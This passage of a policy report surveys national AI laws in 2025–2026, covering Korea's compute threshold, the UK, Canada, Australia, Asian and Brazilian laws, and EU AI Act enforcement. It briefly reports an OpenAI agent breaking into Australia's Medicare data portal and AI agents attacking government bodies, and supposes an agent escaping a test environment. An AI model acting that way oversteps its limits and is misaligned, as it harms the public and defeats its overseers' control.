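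Min was right about the law as it stood in January 2026. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry said in September 2025 that no Korean or foreign model met the compute threshold, but that it expected such models to appear. In January the ministry still believed that no existing model met the criteria. The draft notice is the best evidence for the ministry's side, because a government that wanted a purely symbolic law would have had little reason to write a binding 24-hour reporting rule seven months later, while the industry was asking it to wait.

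### What a compute threshold measures

Whether Article 32 ever matters depends mostly on the compute threshold. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

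A model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10^11) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13) takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

That is more than twice the EU threshold and less than a quarter of the Korean one, so the same model could be subject to the EU's systemic risk duties and have no duties under Article 32. To reach the Korean threshold of 10^26, its developer would have to train it on about 83 trillion tokens, or slightly more than double both its parameters and its training tokens. Reinforcement learning after the main training run would also count, but it would have to use more than three times as much compute as the main run to reach the threshold.

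The result depends heavily on a model's design. Many leading models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need 6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 20 trillion tokens. It would fall below both thresholds despite being five times the size of the first model.

Better methods weaken a fixed threshold further. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in January 2028. A company can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model reason for longer during use, which makes it more capable without adding to its training compute.

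Even so, some developers have probably passed 10^26 operations. SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the complaint against OpenAI under that law assumes that OpenAI is one of them. The ministry's January 2026 statement may well be out of date, and some models may now meet the Korean criteria. Outsiders can't check, because developers rarely publish their training compute.

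Compute is still useful as a first filter because it is much easier to measure than dangerous capabilities, but it works best when the regulator can add models that the filter misses, a power the EU has and Korea lacks. The Korean government could lower the threshold by decree, but the threshold would then also cover more models that are harmless.

### Calls for delay, from Korea and the United States

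American technology companies lobbied on the Act through their trade associations. In October 2025 the CCIA, which represents large US internet and technology companies, complained that the final decree and some 400 pages of guidelines would not be ready before December, leaving companies little more than a month to prepare. It asked the ministry to suspend enforcement for at least six months and preferably a year (CCIA 2025). In November the ministry's revised draft included a grace period of at least a year.

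Domestic pressure is enough to explain the grace period, though CCIA may have influenced its length. The ministry had mentioned a possible grace period in its September draft, before the Americans asked for one. Korean companies wanted one too. In a December 2025 survey, 98 percent of 101 Korean AI startups said they were not ready to comply. At least one lawmaker proposed delaying the law until January 2029. Lee attributes the grace period to these requests and to delays in the EU.

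In August 2026 the Business Software Alliance asked for another delay. It wanted the ministry to hold back the binding notice until a working group on improving the Act had finished, so that companies would not have to build procedures for rules that might soon change. The ministry had set up the group in March with academics, industry associations (including the Alliance) and civil society groups. The Alliance expected the group to discuss whether training compute was still the right criterion. That is a fair question, but waiting would have left Article 32 without binding details for longer.

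Trump's 2025 threats against foreign digital rules mainly targeted taxes and platform laws. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US Commerce Department's advice on the law, only tells American companies to check their compliance before they enter the Korean market. The Act's maximum fine of $20,000 gives Washington little reason to start a trade dispute, so the Act's survival is weak evidence that a binding rule can withstand American pressure. The 24-hour notice would be a better test, because the companies clearly dislike it.

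### Amendments in both directions

The Assembly passed the first amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect, and the amendment's last parts came into force on 21 July 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The changes mostly promote AI. For example, public bodies are to give priority to AI products when they buy, and the government must support people with poor access to AI, such as job seekers and farmers.

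Lawmakers introduced nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Several would make the law stricter. A bill led by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This would fill the largest gap in Article 32 by letting the government act on dangerous models that used too little compute to be covered by that article. A Democratic Party bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The small Progressive Party wants AI that assigns work or manages staff to count as high-impact.

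Other bills would loosen the rules. One would remove the labeling duty when AI only helps with simple editing, such as correcting colors. Another would confirm that companies may train AI on data that is not personal.

Both large parties introduced stricter bills, so AI safety does not yet divide Korean politics along party lines. But bills are easy to introduce, and members of the current Assembly introduced 477 that mention AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. In early August, all nine bills on the AI Basic Act were still at an early stage.

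In response to the many AI bills, the presidential council on AI strategy adopted a set of principles on 6 November 2026, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Under these principles, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they propose new ones, except in defense and national security, which the Act does not cover. The government intends to clarify companies' existing duties instead of adding more. It will legislate quickly only if misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, safety or fundamental rights that existing laws can't deal with. The council also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

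These principles put the Act at the center of Korean AI law, which makes repeal less likely. They also make new frontier duties less likely before something goes wrong. Kim Sung-won's bill could still fit them, either as an amendment to the Act or under the national security exception.

### Will the grace period end in January 2027?

The grace period lasts at least one year, so it can't end before 22 January 2027. Officials said in January 2026 that they might extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. In July, Lee still treated an extension as an open question. She recommended phasing in enforcement and raising the fines instead.

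The ministry seems more likely than not to extend the grace period on fines. In the autumn of 2026 it was still revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, and companies can reasonably object to being fined under criteria that the government considers unclear. That objection is much weaker for Article 32, which concerns a handful of very large developers that already prepare similar documents for the EU and California. The ministry could end the grace period for them and extend it for everyone else.

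## Countries that legislated lightly, waited or withdrew, 2025–2026

South Korea kept its AI law but suspended the fines. The governments of Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia had all proposed or promised binding AI rules before Trump returned to office, but none had adopted them by the end of 2025. All three countries are democracies and close allies of the United States, which makes them a good comparison for the EU and Korea. Their reasons for not adopting the rules differed, and Australia announced new rules in November 2026.

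### Canada's bill lapses

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of a bill that would also have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses. It was Canada's first attempt at broad AI regulation, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), but it left much of the necessary detail to regulations that the government never published. Even if Parliament had passed it, developers would not yet have known exactly what they had to do.

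On 6 January 2025 Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) lapsed because the parliamentary session ended. It had been before Parliament for nearly three years "without producing a single enforceable rule", as Stevenson and da Mota write in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*. Trump took office two weeks later, so the lapse was not a response to US deregulation under him.

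Before Canada's April 2025 election, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) noted that the next government would have to reintroduce the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) or draft a new bill if it wanted an AI law. Mark Carney's Liberals won, and by May 2026 they had done neither, according to *Sixteen Months After AIDA Died* (Hamamoto, 2026). Evan Solomon, the minister responsible, described his approach as "light, tight, right". The slogan doesn't explain why he preferred light regulation, so it doesn't show how much the American position mattered.

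Canada's government has since published a national strategy called "AI for All". Stevenson and da Mota think it should coordinate its existing rules before writing new ones. That may be sensible for AI in banking or health care, where regulators already exist. But it would do little about frontier models, because Canada has no federal AI law that covers them.

### The United Kingdom's missing bill

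Britain's new Labour government, led by Keir Starmer, set out its planned laws in the King's Speech in July 2024. It said it would seek to place requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", as Bond reported in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The planned bill went further than Biden's order because it would have made companies give their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing.

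The bill never appeared. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that the government repeatedly put it off for fear of a backlash from the new US administration. Among these countries, this is the clearest evidence that American pressure, or the expectation of it, stopped a safety law, but it comes from press reports rather than a minister's public statement. The same article suggests that the government may also have delayed because it had not decided what the law would contain. A senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals".

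The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 also contained no AI bill, an absence IAPP (2026) called conspicuous. According to DLA Piper (2026), the government had chosen to deal with AI through reforms of particular sectors. One planned bill would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled environments.

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn, after Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. In September a government spokesperson said "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Ministers then gave several different answers about what should be added to the framework.

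Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build one and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners could sue a developer who trains on unlicensed material, but that is different from the law forbidding the training. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law would only stop companies from training such models in Britain, and the ones British people use come from abroad.

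Within days Narayan sounded more willing to act. In a speech reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026), he said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and called a major AI cyberattack on Britain likely, "if not inevitable". The government was considering stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. Later that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had proposed a new clause for the bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

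The clause had not become law by 18 November, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The cross-party committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. It has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, learning of an incident, or prevailing when it thinks a model is more dangerous than the developer does.

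The MPs listed ten gaps. Among other things, Britain lacked a legal right of access to models, mandatory incident reporting, independent checks of companies' safety claims, controls on models that companies use internally, and a power to stop a deployment. The MPs recommended targeted legislation and a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, similarly called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. Speaking in Doha on 5 December, she compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. She contrasted the AI Security Institute's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year, at least 25,000 times as much.

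Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law the next day. He told the BBC that frontier models appear first in the United States and later in China, so a British law that cut off the country's access to them would be counterproductive. He also said that safety was not something "any one country could pass a law for" by itself (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). The government prefers an international agreement, which it hopes to reach as president of the G20 in 2027 under the name "Manchester Compact" (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

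Reynolds cited the United States as a supplier of technology, not as a government that might retaliate. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice and kept selling in Europe. Britain is a smaller market, and developers might well release some models there later if they had to wait for a test, but a delay of a few weeks would be much less harmful than losing access.

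His position is also hard to reconcile with the clause on inspections. A person can support a power to test models when there is cause for concern without requiring a test of every model before release. If Parliament adopts the clause, Britain could have a binding rule on frontier developers while its ministers still say they oppose one.

### Australia drops mandatory rules, then promises new ones

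Australia's government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against them in an interim report in August 2025. The commission favored relying on existing laws that apply to any technology, to avoid discouraging innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*.

The government followed that advice in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. The law firm MinterEllison explained in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that the government would not mandate guardrails or introduce a separate AI act. It would instead build on Australia's "robust existing" laws, as quoted by IAPP. A new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test AI but would have no mandatory guardrails to enforce. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, the academics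 Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a major reversal.

Both reasons were domestic. Australia's retreat is therefore better evidence that countries responded to shared economic pressure than that they gave in to American threats. A government that wants AI investment has a motive to drop costly rules even without American pressure. The plan came nine days before Trump's executive order against state AI laws, but it followed months of argument within Australia.

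Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed direction on 15 July 2026 and promised to pass mandatory AI standards by early 2027, after talks with the states. Much of the promise had little to do with frontier safety. Data centers would have to pay for new power supply, and Albanese rejected calls to weaken copyright for AI companies, according to CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026).

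In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government ordered a rapid review in September, after OpenAI had reported the breach, so the breach probably doesn't explain the July speech. But it led Albanese to announce on 10 November a frontier AI regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties".

Australia's proposal would require every frontier AI company operating in the country to let independent evaluators examine its models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security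 obligations*. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations and mandatory reporting when a model acts against its developer's intentions.

The legislation Australia has announced would be stricter on independent evaluation than the laws of California and New York, neither of which requires outside testing. It could still change a great deal, as New York's RAISE Act did when Hochul rewrote it. Until it passes, Australia has no more binding rules on frontier developers than Canada does.

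Australia's change of course still counts against a simple version of the claim that democracies retreat from regulation together and don't return to it. The government went from rejecting mandatory guardrails to proposing a frontier regulator in less than a year. Breese mentions reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in the United States and Canada too. Such incidents, as well as Anthropic's Mythos model, could push several countries back toward regulation together.

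### Japan and Taiwan pass laws without penalties

Japan's government seemed to favor strong AI regulation in early 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But on 28 May 2025, parliament passed a law, usually called the AI Promotion Act, to encourage AI development and use. In its official outline, the Cabinet Office says the law aims to make Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

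Japan's AI law has four chapters, according to the English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). They cover general principles, basic measures such as support for research, a national AI plan, and a strategic headquarters within the government. None is devoted to penalties. Businesses "shall cooperate" with the government's measures, and discussions in parliament indicated that this includes foreign companies, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

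The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the law as a significant transition from Japan's earlier reliance on soft law. This is true of the law's form, because cooperation is now a statutory duty, but a company that declines to cooperate faces no fine under the Act. The OECD's *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026) characterizes the approach as encouraging voluntary action. Japan's AI law therefore contains no binding rule in the sense used here. The government could use its new headquarters to prepare stricter measures, but frontier model developers have no specific safety duty under the Act today.

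Taiwan's legislature passed its Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the law took effect on 14 January 2026, eight days before South Korea's law of nearly the same name. The two laws differ in substance. Taiwan's has only 20 clauses, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, and places no obligations on the private sector, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*.

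The Act mostly gives the government work to do. It sets out seven principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, and requires the digital ministry to write a risk classification framework in line with international practice, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). On 21 May 2026, the cabinet announced a committee to carry out the Act, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Later rules might attach duties to the risk classes. But a country that waits to see which international practice prevails will probably end up following others on frontier models.

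### Vietnam and Kazakhstan regulate AI systems

Vietnam and Kazakhstan had no dedicated AI law in January 2025, but both have since adopted binding ones. They offer little evidence about democracies, because Vietnam is a one-party state and Kazakhstan has no competitive national elections. They do show that US deregulation did not deter every government from legislating.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law borrows many concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. It covers the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems, under Article 1 of the National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also applies to some companies abroad, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Vietnam's AI law now in force*.

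Vietnam's law can impose duties on a company that offers a chatbot built on a frontier model there, but those duties depend on the system's risk. In this respect, the law resembles the EU's rules on high-risk systems more than its rules on general-purpose models.

Much of Vietnam's AI law has yet to take practical effect. Systems already in operation have 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field, which puts their deadlines between March and September 2027. Many provisions also await more detailed rules. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI provisions of an earlier Vietnamese law on the digital technology industry still apply. Rajah & Tann's lawyers write that the new law replaces them, while Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that they continue to apply alongside it.

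Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed an AI law on 17 November 2025, which took effect on 18 January 2026. It was the first such law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia, according to *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026). The law classifies AI systems by their effect on safety and on people's rights (EY, 2025). Owners and holders of a system must manage its risks, keep it safe and reliable, and help users with problems (*Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence*, Tengrinews). Anyone who distributes synthetic content must label it.

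These duties could apply to a frontier developer that owns a system used in Kazakhstan, but no differently than to the owner of any other AI system. The law treats AI as a tool that people use for particular purposes and assigns responsibility according to each person's role in operating it. That approach works well for a faulty medical program, but less well for an agent that escapes from a developer's test environment abroad before anyone in Kazakhstan has used it.

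### Brazil's bill waits in the lower house

Brazil came close to passing a broad AI law just before the United States deregulated. The Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, after senators proposed almost 200 amendments and the party groups reached an agreement (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill sorts AI systems by risk and sets different rules for each level.

Brazil's Senate sent its AI bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In May 2026 the bill was expected back on the Chamber's agenda, along with a second bill, from the government, to create a national system of AI regulation. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that the text, if left unchanged, could undermine the legal predictability it was meant to provide.

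Brazil's AI bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies on 5 November 2026. Part of the debate by then was about copyright, because AI developers would have to pay the owners of works they use, including news publishers (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). The delay is weak evidence of a retreat, because the deputies have not rejected the bill and a copyright dispute could have delayed it without any change in their views on safety.

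### Positions in January 2025 and December 2026

| Country | January 2025 | Latest known position, 2026 | Duty on frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AI bill lapsed on 6 January | National strategy; no successor bill by May | No federal AI safety duty |
| United Kingdom | Law on the most powerful models promised, no bill | No frontier AI law; clause on inspections and testing proposed in October | No; testing is voluntary |
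| Australia | Mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI proposed | Guardrails dropped in 2025; frontier regulator announced in November | Planned, not yet law |
| Japan | No AI-specific law | AI Promotion Act in force since June 2025 | General duty to cooperate, without a penalty |
| Taiwan | Draft basic act | Basic act in force since 14 January | No |
| Vietnam | No dedicated AI law | Binding law in force since 1 March; existing systems have until 2027 | Only through rules on AI systems |
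| Kazakhstan | No AI-specific law | Binding law in force since 18 January | Only through rules on AI systems |
| Brazil | Bill approved by the Senate | Bill still in the Chamber of Deputies in November | No; the bill is not law |

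## What the EU postponed, kept and enforced, November 2025 to December 2026

The European Union also retreated from part of its AI Act. In July 2026 it postponed the rules for high-risk systems by a year or more. But it kept the duties on general-purpose models, and on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. By early December the Commission had sent questions to dozens of developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but no fine was publicly known.

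### The AI Omnibus

In EU jargon, an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments vote, agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started on 2 August. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the rest of the package so that the new dates would take effect before then.

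| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
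| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The high-risk rules deal with problems such as biased results, poor accuracy and weak security. Some products will remain exempt even after the delay ends. According to the regulation's preamble, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules begin can keep selling the same design without meeting them, unless it changes the design significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could escape the rules for years, although few software companies leave a product unchanged for that long.

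The Omnibus also included smaller concessions. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Mid-sized companies get some of the relief that small ones already had, such as simpler documentation. Machinery is no longer under the Act's main high-risk regime and will get equivalent requirements under its own safety law.

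Other changes made the Act stricter by banning tools designed to undress people in photographs or to produce child sexual abuse material. The bans also apply to a general image generator if its provider could foresee that users would reliably produce such material with it and did not take reasonable precautions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on "nudification" to the scandal over xAI's Grok, a case in which South Korea's law would have required only a label.

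The AI Office also gained exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model. The Office therefore supervises ChatGPT as well as the OpenAI model behind it, while a national authority supervises a bank's chatbot built on the same model. The Office now also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For the systems it supervises, it can conduct on-site inspections, accept binding commitments and impose fines.

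The Omnibus did not change the model duties, but it removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a formal kind of EU decision. This makes little difference to companies, because they can still rely on any code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The Commission also withdrew the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. It announced the plan to withdraw it in February 2025, because it expected no agreement on the directive, and completed the withdrawal later that year. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission made the announcement on the day of Vance's speech in Paris, but it had almost certainly made the decision before he spoke. The directive had never become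 law, so its withdrawal removed no existing duty.

### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

The official explanation is that the tools for compliance were not ready. The Act states in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve, and technical standards are supposed to tell companies how to build and test one. European standards bodies were late with them, and the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives the missing standards as the reason for the delay. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 national governments had told the Commission which authority would serve as the contact point for supervision, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet.

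The Commission's original proposal fits this explanation best. The rules would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards or other tools were available, or 12 months after for AI built into products. Without that confirmation, they would have begun on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* recounts that the Council and Parliament rejected the link to standards and chose fixed dates. Those dates were the latest that the Commission's version allowed. They gave businesses certainty but denied the public any chance of an earlier start, since companies will have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early that year.

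The lack of technical standards doesn't explain the rest of the Omnibus. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for the Parliament's research service, the Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from relaxing the duty to train staff, which didn't depend on technical standards. The new timetable would save between €68 million and €204 million.

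Worry about competitiveness explains these changes better and is well documented. Draghi warned in a 2024 report that excessive regulation could put European companies at a disadvantage. In February 2025 the Commission made simpler rules a general objective, and that October the heads of government asked for more simplification of digital law and an end to over-regulation. Draghi wrote before Trump returned to office, so the campaign did not begin as a response to Trump. The estimated saving is surprisingly small for such a campaign, at less than one euro a year per EU resident. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical, so lawmakers had no full study of how much the delay would harm the people the rules protect.

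The evidence that American pressure had an effect is weaker. US officials had pressed the EU through Vance's speech, Trump's tariff threats and the US Mission's objections to the code of practice. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that pressure through trade negotiations, along with demands from industry and national governments, was reshaping the EU's priorities in enforcing its digital laws. American companies also lobbied through CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. It asked for the two fixed dates that became law, but the Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible dates, so their adoption is poor evidence of CCIA Europe's influence.

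Neither the preamble nor Niestadt's briefing mentions a US demand as a reason for the Omnibus, but that proves little because governments rarely write such reasons into a law. The changes themselves are better evidence. A concession to Washington would presumably have loosened the duties on OpenAI, Google and other American developers, but the EU kept those duties and gave the AI Office more power over the same companies' products. The main relief went to makers and users of high-risk systems, many of them European. The tariff threats also had not stopped the Commission from punishing American companies. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission fined large technology companies billions of euros under other laws in the last week of July 2026. American pressure may have encouraged Europeans who already wanted a delay, but the record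 does not show that it was decisive.

On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A majority of that size must include many members with no wish to please Trump. The count doesn't show how many members were worried about standards and how many about competitiveness, because both groups would have voted yes.

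Support was much lower on 16 June, when Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, found that the right-wing Patriots for Europe refused to back the compromise and that French liberals and socialists largely abstained. Opposition to the delay probably did not cause the drop in support, since the March text already had fixed dates.

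### Why the model rules survived

None of the official reasons for delay applied to general-purpose models. The duties on their providers had taken effect in August 2025. Providers could already use the code of practice to comply, so they did not have to wait for a standard. The Commission enforces the rules itself, so it did not need 27 governments to set up authorities first.

The competitiveness argument was weak here too. The Act's model rules will overwhelmingly affect companies from outside Europe, as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* observes. Mistral is the obvious exception. A European government that wants to relieve its own manufacturers, hospitals and banks gains much more from postponing the high-risk rules than from loosening a few duties on Anthropic and Google. This is an inference from who bears the costs, and no official has given it as the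 reason.

The Commission left the model duties out of its proposed delays in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the alarming events of 2026 don't explain that decision. Mythos may have discouraged lawmakers from adding a delay for models during the final negotiations. The Hugging Face attack became public on 21 July, after the Omnibus had been signed, which was too late to change it.

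### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The Commission can now act against a provider in steps. If it suspects, for example, that a company tests dangerous agents in an insecure environment, it can start by requesting documents and information under Article 91. A company that ignores the first request gets a second, and if it ignores that too, it risks a fine for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

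Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give them access. Under Article 93, it can order the provider to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider before such an order (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The provider can offer commitments during the dialogue, which the Commission can then make binding. For instance, if a company promised to run its agents on machines without internet access and the Commission made that promise binding, breaking it would be illegal.

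The Commission's last resort is a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million. Detailed procedures for evaluations and fines came into force on 10 August 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarizes them. Before it fines a company, the Commission must open proceedings, present preliminary findings, and let the company see the file and answer in writing. These steps made a fine for bad safety practices unlikely in the first few months.

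Restricting a model would hurt a provider faster than a fine would, but it would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model. Cornelißen advises developers to make sure they can switch models easily. He points out that the American government had already blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, so European customers can lose access to a model because of an American decision as well as an EU one.

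The Commission also set up a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers to report violations, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model to complain about its provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels could matter a good deal, because most of what a regulator wants to know about frontier models happens inside the companies that develop them. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office.

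### Thirty-six evaluators and the question of access

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when the powers took effect, The Next Web reported. The Commission's guidance names four main systemic risks, so an even split would leave about nine people to cover each risk for every frontier developer in the world. In a reply to a member of Parliament, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, put the AI safety unit's staff slightly higher, at more than 40 of the more than 140 people in the whole Office. Most of the 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. On 31 July the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the Office, McNeil reported.

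Five members of Parliament from different political groups had complained to the Commission on 18 May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Negotiators had agreed on the Omnibus eleven days earlier. Its preamble also calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical knowledge, but provides no money.

More money might not solve the AI Office's hiring problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, who said the pool of European AI talent is very small. Sought-after experts often move to the United States for higher pay or prefer European cities with a larger AI industry than Brussels. The AI Office needs people who could work for the companies it supervises, and it can't match those companies' salaries.

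In the months before August 2026, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission did not yet have the power to demand access and depended on Anthropic's goodwill. This was a serious gap because the White House had already changed its policy in response to Mythos, while the European body responsible for such models could not properly test it.

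By 10 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, test Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. No order under Article 92 is publicly known, so the companies seem to have agreed to the tests. The Commission had gained the power to compel them weeks earlier, which may well have helped persuade them. ENISA focuses on cyberattacks, however, so its tests do not replace evaluations of biological risks or loss of control.

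### From the first requests to the November questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes as a lawyer who represents model providers. He found the Office very cooperative in the first year and thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have prepared.

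Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Office also approached more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. Some leading developers received no request in August because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

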